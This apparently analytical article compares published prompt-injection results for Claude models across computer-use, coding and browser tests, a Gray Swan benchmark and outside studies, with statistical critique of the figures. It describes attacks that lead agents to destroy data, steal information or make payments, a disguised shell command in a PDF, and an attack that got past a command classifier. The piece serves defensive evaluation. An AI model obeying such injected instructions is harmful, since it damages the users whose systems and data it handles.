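In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in the computer-use test when it used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it responds. Anthropic concluded that it needed a stronger attacker and worked with Gray Swan to get one. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives results against the new attacker. Against the same Opus 4.5 model, with extended thinking and no safeguards, 28.0% of single attempts succeeded, and an attack succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios.

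Opus 4.6 did somewhat better. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers given up to 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Adding classifiers as safeguards cut the single-attempt rate by nearly half, to 9.7%, but attackers given up to 200 attempts still succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios.

If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

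1 − (1 − 0.178)^200

which is so close to 100% that the attacker would fail about once in a hundred quadrillion tries. The attacker would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The observed figure is far lower, so the attempts cannot all have had the same independent chance.

The simplest explanation is that the scenarios differed greatly in difficulty. All the 200-attempt figures in that table are multiples of one-fourteenth, and Anthropic's later reports describe a test with 14 scenarios, so 78.6% almost certainly means that attacks succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios. In the other three, Claude withstood all 200 attempts. If the successes were spread evenly over the 11, about 23% of attempts on each would have worked, which gives exactly the published averages, though the actual spread was probably less even.

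The average rate therefore describes hardly any of the particular situations a user might face. In some tasks, an attack works on the second or third try, while in others it may fail for as long as the attacker keeps trying. Even 200 failures do not prove that a scenario is safe, because if the attempts were independent, they would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

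### Opus 5 operating a computer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports a much larger improvement. The table below gives computer-use results for four models, all with extended thinking. The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from the February card, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the July card.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios lost within 200 attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios lost within 200 attempts, with safeguards |
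|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The 0.54% for Opus 5 corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time, often enough to expect a success within a couple of dozen tries.

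The safeguards made little difference to Opus 5. Without extended thinking, attacks on it succeeded 0.39% of the time with the safeguards off and 0.43% with them on, a difference of one successful attempt, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise. Attacks succeeded in one scenario whether the safeguards were on or off, so a classifier does not guarantee protection. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by about a quarter, but attacks succeeded in eight scenarios with them and seven without. With only 14 scenarios, a difference of one means very little.

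Comparisons within one system card are more reliable than comparisons between cards, because Anthropic changes its tests. In February it said it would use the stronger computer-use attacker in all future reports, so the whole column may be comparable, but the attacker could have improved by July. The fall from seven scenarios to one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 does not depend on the attacker staying the same between reports, and it is too large to be explained by random variation between attempts alone.

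### Coding and browsers

Results from attacks on coding agents are also relevant, because Claude ran HiddenLayer's command through a shell, much as a coding agent would. A test that covers only graphical interfaces could miss attacks that use the shell.

In February, Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack, with or without safeguards. In July, attacks succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. The test had probably become harder, though the newer model may have been worse. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.56% with extended thinking and 0.41% without it, and the classifiers, which Anthropic calls probes in this card, reduced both to 0.18%.

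In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, almost the same rate as in computer use, but the successes were spread across a much larger share of the scenarios. At least one attack worked in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with one of the 14 in computer use. With probes on, attacks still worked in four of the 40 coding scenarios.

The coding figures also call for caution because Anthropic trained the attacker on an earlier set of models and then used it on the latest ones. If that set included Opus 4.8, some of the improvement may reflect attacks tailored to the older model. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

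The browser test uses a different method, with attacks supplied by professional testers and ten attempts in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, across 11 environments. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% succeeded, across 81 environments.

More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more capable in several dangerous fields, did nearly as well as Opus 5 in computer use, but 29.7% of browser attempts against it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best browser result without safeguards, with 0.93% of attempts succeeding. In computer use, however, 2.25% of attempts against it succeeded, a higher rate than for Opus 5. Because resistance varied by setting, a company needs a figure for the setting in which it will use an agent.

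For its browser products, Anthropic also tested auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The probes examine incoming content and the classifier examines the agent's next action, so an attack has to get past both. None of the attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. The Decoder covered this result in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

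The classifiers had improved a lot by November 2025. In that month's browser test, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the new ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic said at the time that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

Still, even with no successful attacks in 129 environments, the true failure rate in environments of that kind could be as high as about 2%. The two layers also may not fail independently, since an instruction that looks like a normal part of the task could lead to an action that also looks normal. The AI Now Institute's attack on Claude Code got past a command classifier in roughly this way, although the institute tested earlier models.

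### A benchmark that includes destroying data

Anthropic's account of the computer-use test does not specify what the attacker was trying to make Claude do, so readers cannot tell from the results how Claude would respond to a command to delete everything. Claude might refuse such a command more readily than a subtler request.

The closest test is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the company built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tool use. The attacks are meant to cause harm that is hard to undo, such as destroying data, stealing private information, compromising a system or making an unwanted payment.

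An attacker who made up to 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The chance was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a single attempt, it was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards.

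Gray Swan and its partners fixed the benchmark's 1,130 attacks in advance, choosing ones that worked well across the models in a human competition. The benchmark therefore measures how well Claude resists strong attacks written for other targets, not how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it. That probably explains part of the low rate. An adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in half of the computer-use scenarios, while the chance of a successful attack on this benchmark was only 5.5%.

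Anthropic gives one rate for all the goals, so readers cannot tell from it whether Claude resisted data destruction better or worse than theft, or whether any of the destructive scenarios used a disguised command like HiddenLayer's.

### Models released since September 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 and much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Avoiding such actions could matter as much as resisting injection in an attack like HiddenLayer's, because a model that has failed to recognise an injected instruction may still stop before wiping a disk.

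Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than previous models to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists the model's handling of pasted text among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5 and call for different prompting.

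Pasted text arrives as part of the user's message, so training a model to distrust tool results gives less protection against malicious instructions in it. Classifiers that scan only tool results would miss them. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, Claude opened the PDF itself, but a user could just as easily have pasted the set-up instructions into the request.

Other recent models have also become more resistant to indirect injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, notes the improvement, and Pogorelec (2026) reports the same for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

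### Two outside tests that seem to disagree

Two tests by outside researchers produced very different results for Opus 4.5. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%. In end-to-end tests on *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, first published in 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the attack success rate was 83% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for Opus 4.6.

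Much of the gap comes from what each test counts. The competition's rate is a share of all attempts by hundreds of participants, who submit many poor attacks on the way to a good one. RedTeamCUA's rate is a share of test cases that the researchers had prepared, so participants' failed drafts do not lower it.

The tasks also differed. The competition covered coding and other tool use as well as computer use, while RedTeamCUA covers only computer use, in a virtual machine connected to copies of web platforms. To succeed in the competition, participants had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user.

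In an end-to-end test, the agent starts from the user's request and has to reach the hostile content, then carry out the attacker's task. A weak agent may fail at either stage and look safe. Opus 4.5 was a strong agent, so more of the attacks it fell for ended in harm. By contrast, in 2024 attacks on Computer Use often failed because Claude could not scroll properly.

Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.5 span almost the same range, from 0% against the first version of Shade to 28.0% of attempts and 78.6% of scenarios against the second, so RedTeamCUA's 83% is less of an outlier than it looks beside the competition's 0.5%. The two computer-use tests also showed fairly similar improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The attack success rate fell by about 40% in RedTeamCUA and by about 36% for single attempts in Anthropic's test. This similarity makes the direction of progress more credible than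 any single percentage. It also makes a RedTeamCUA figure for Opus 5 worth having, because that model improved much more in Anthropic's test.
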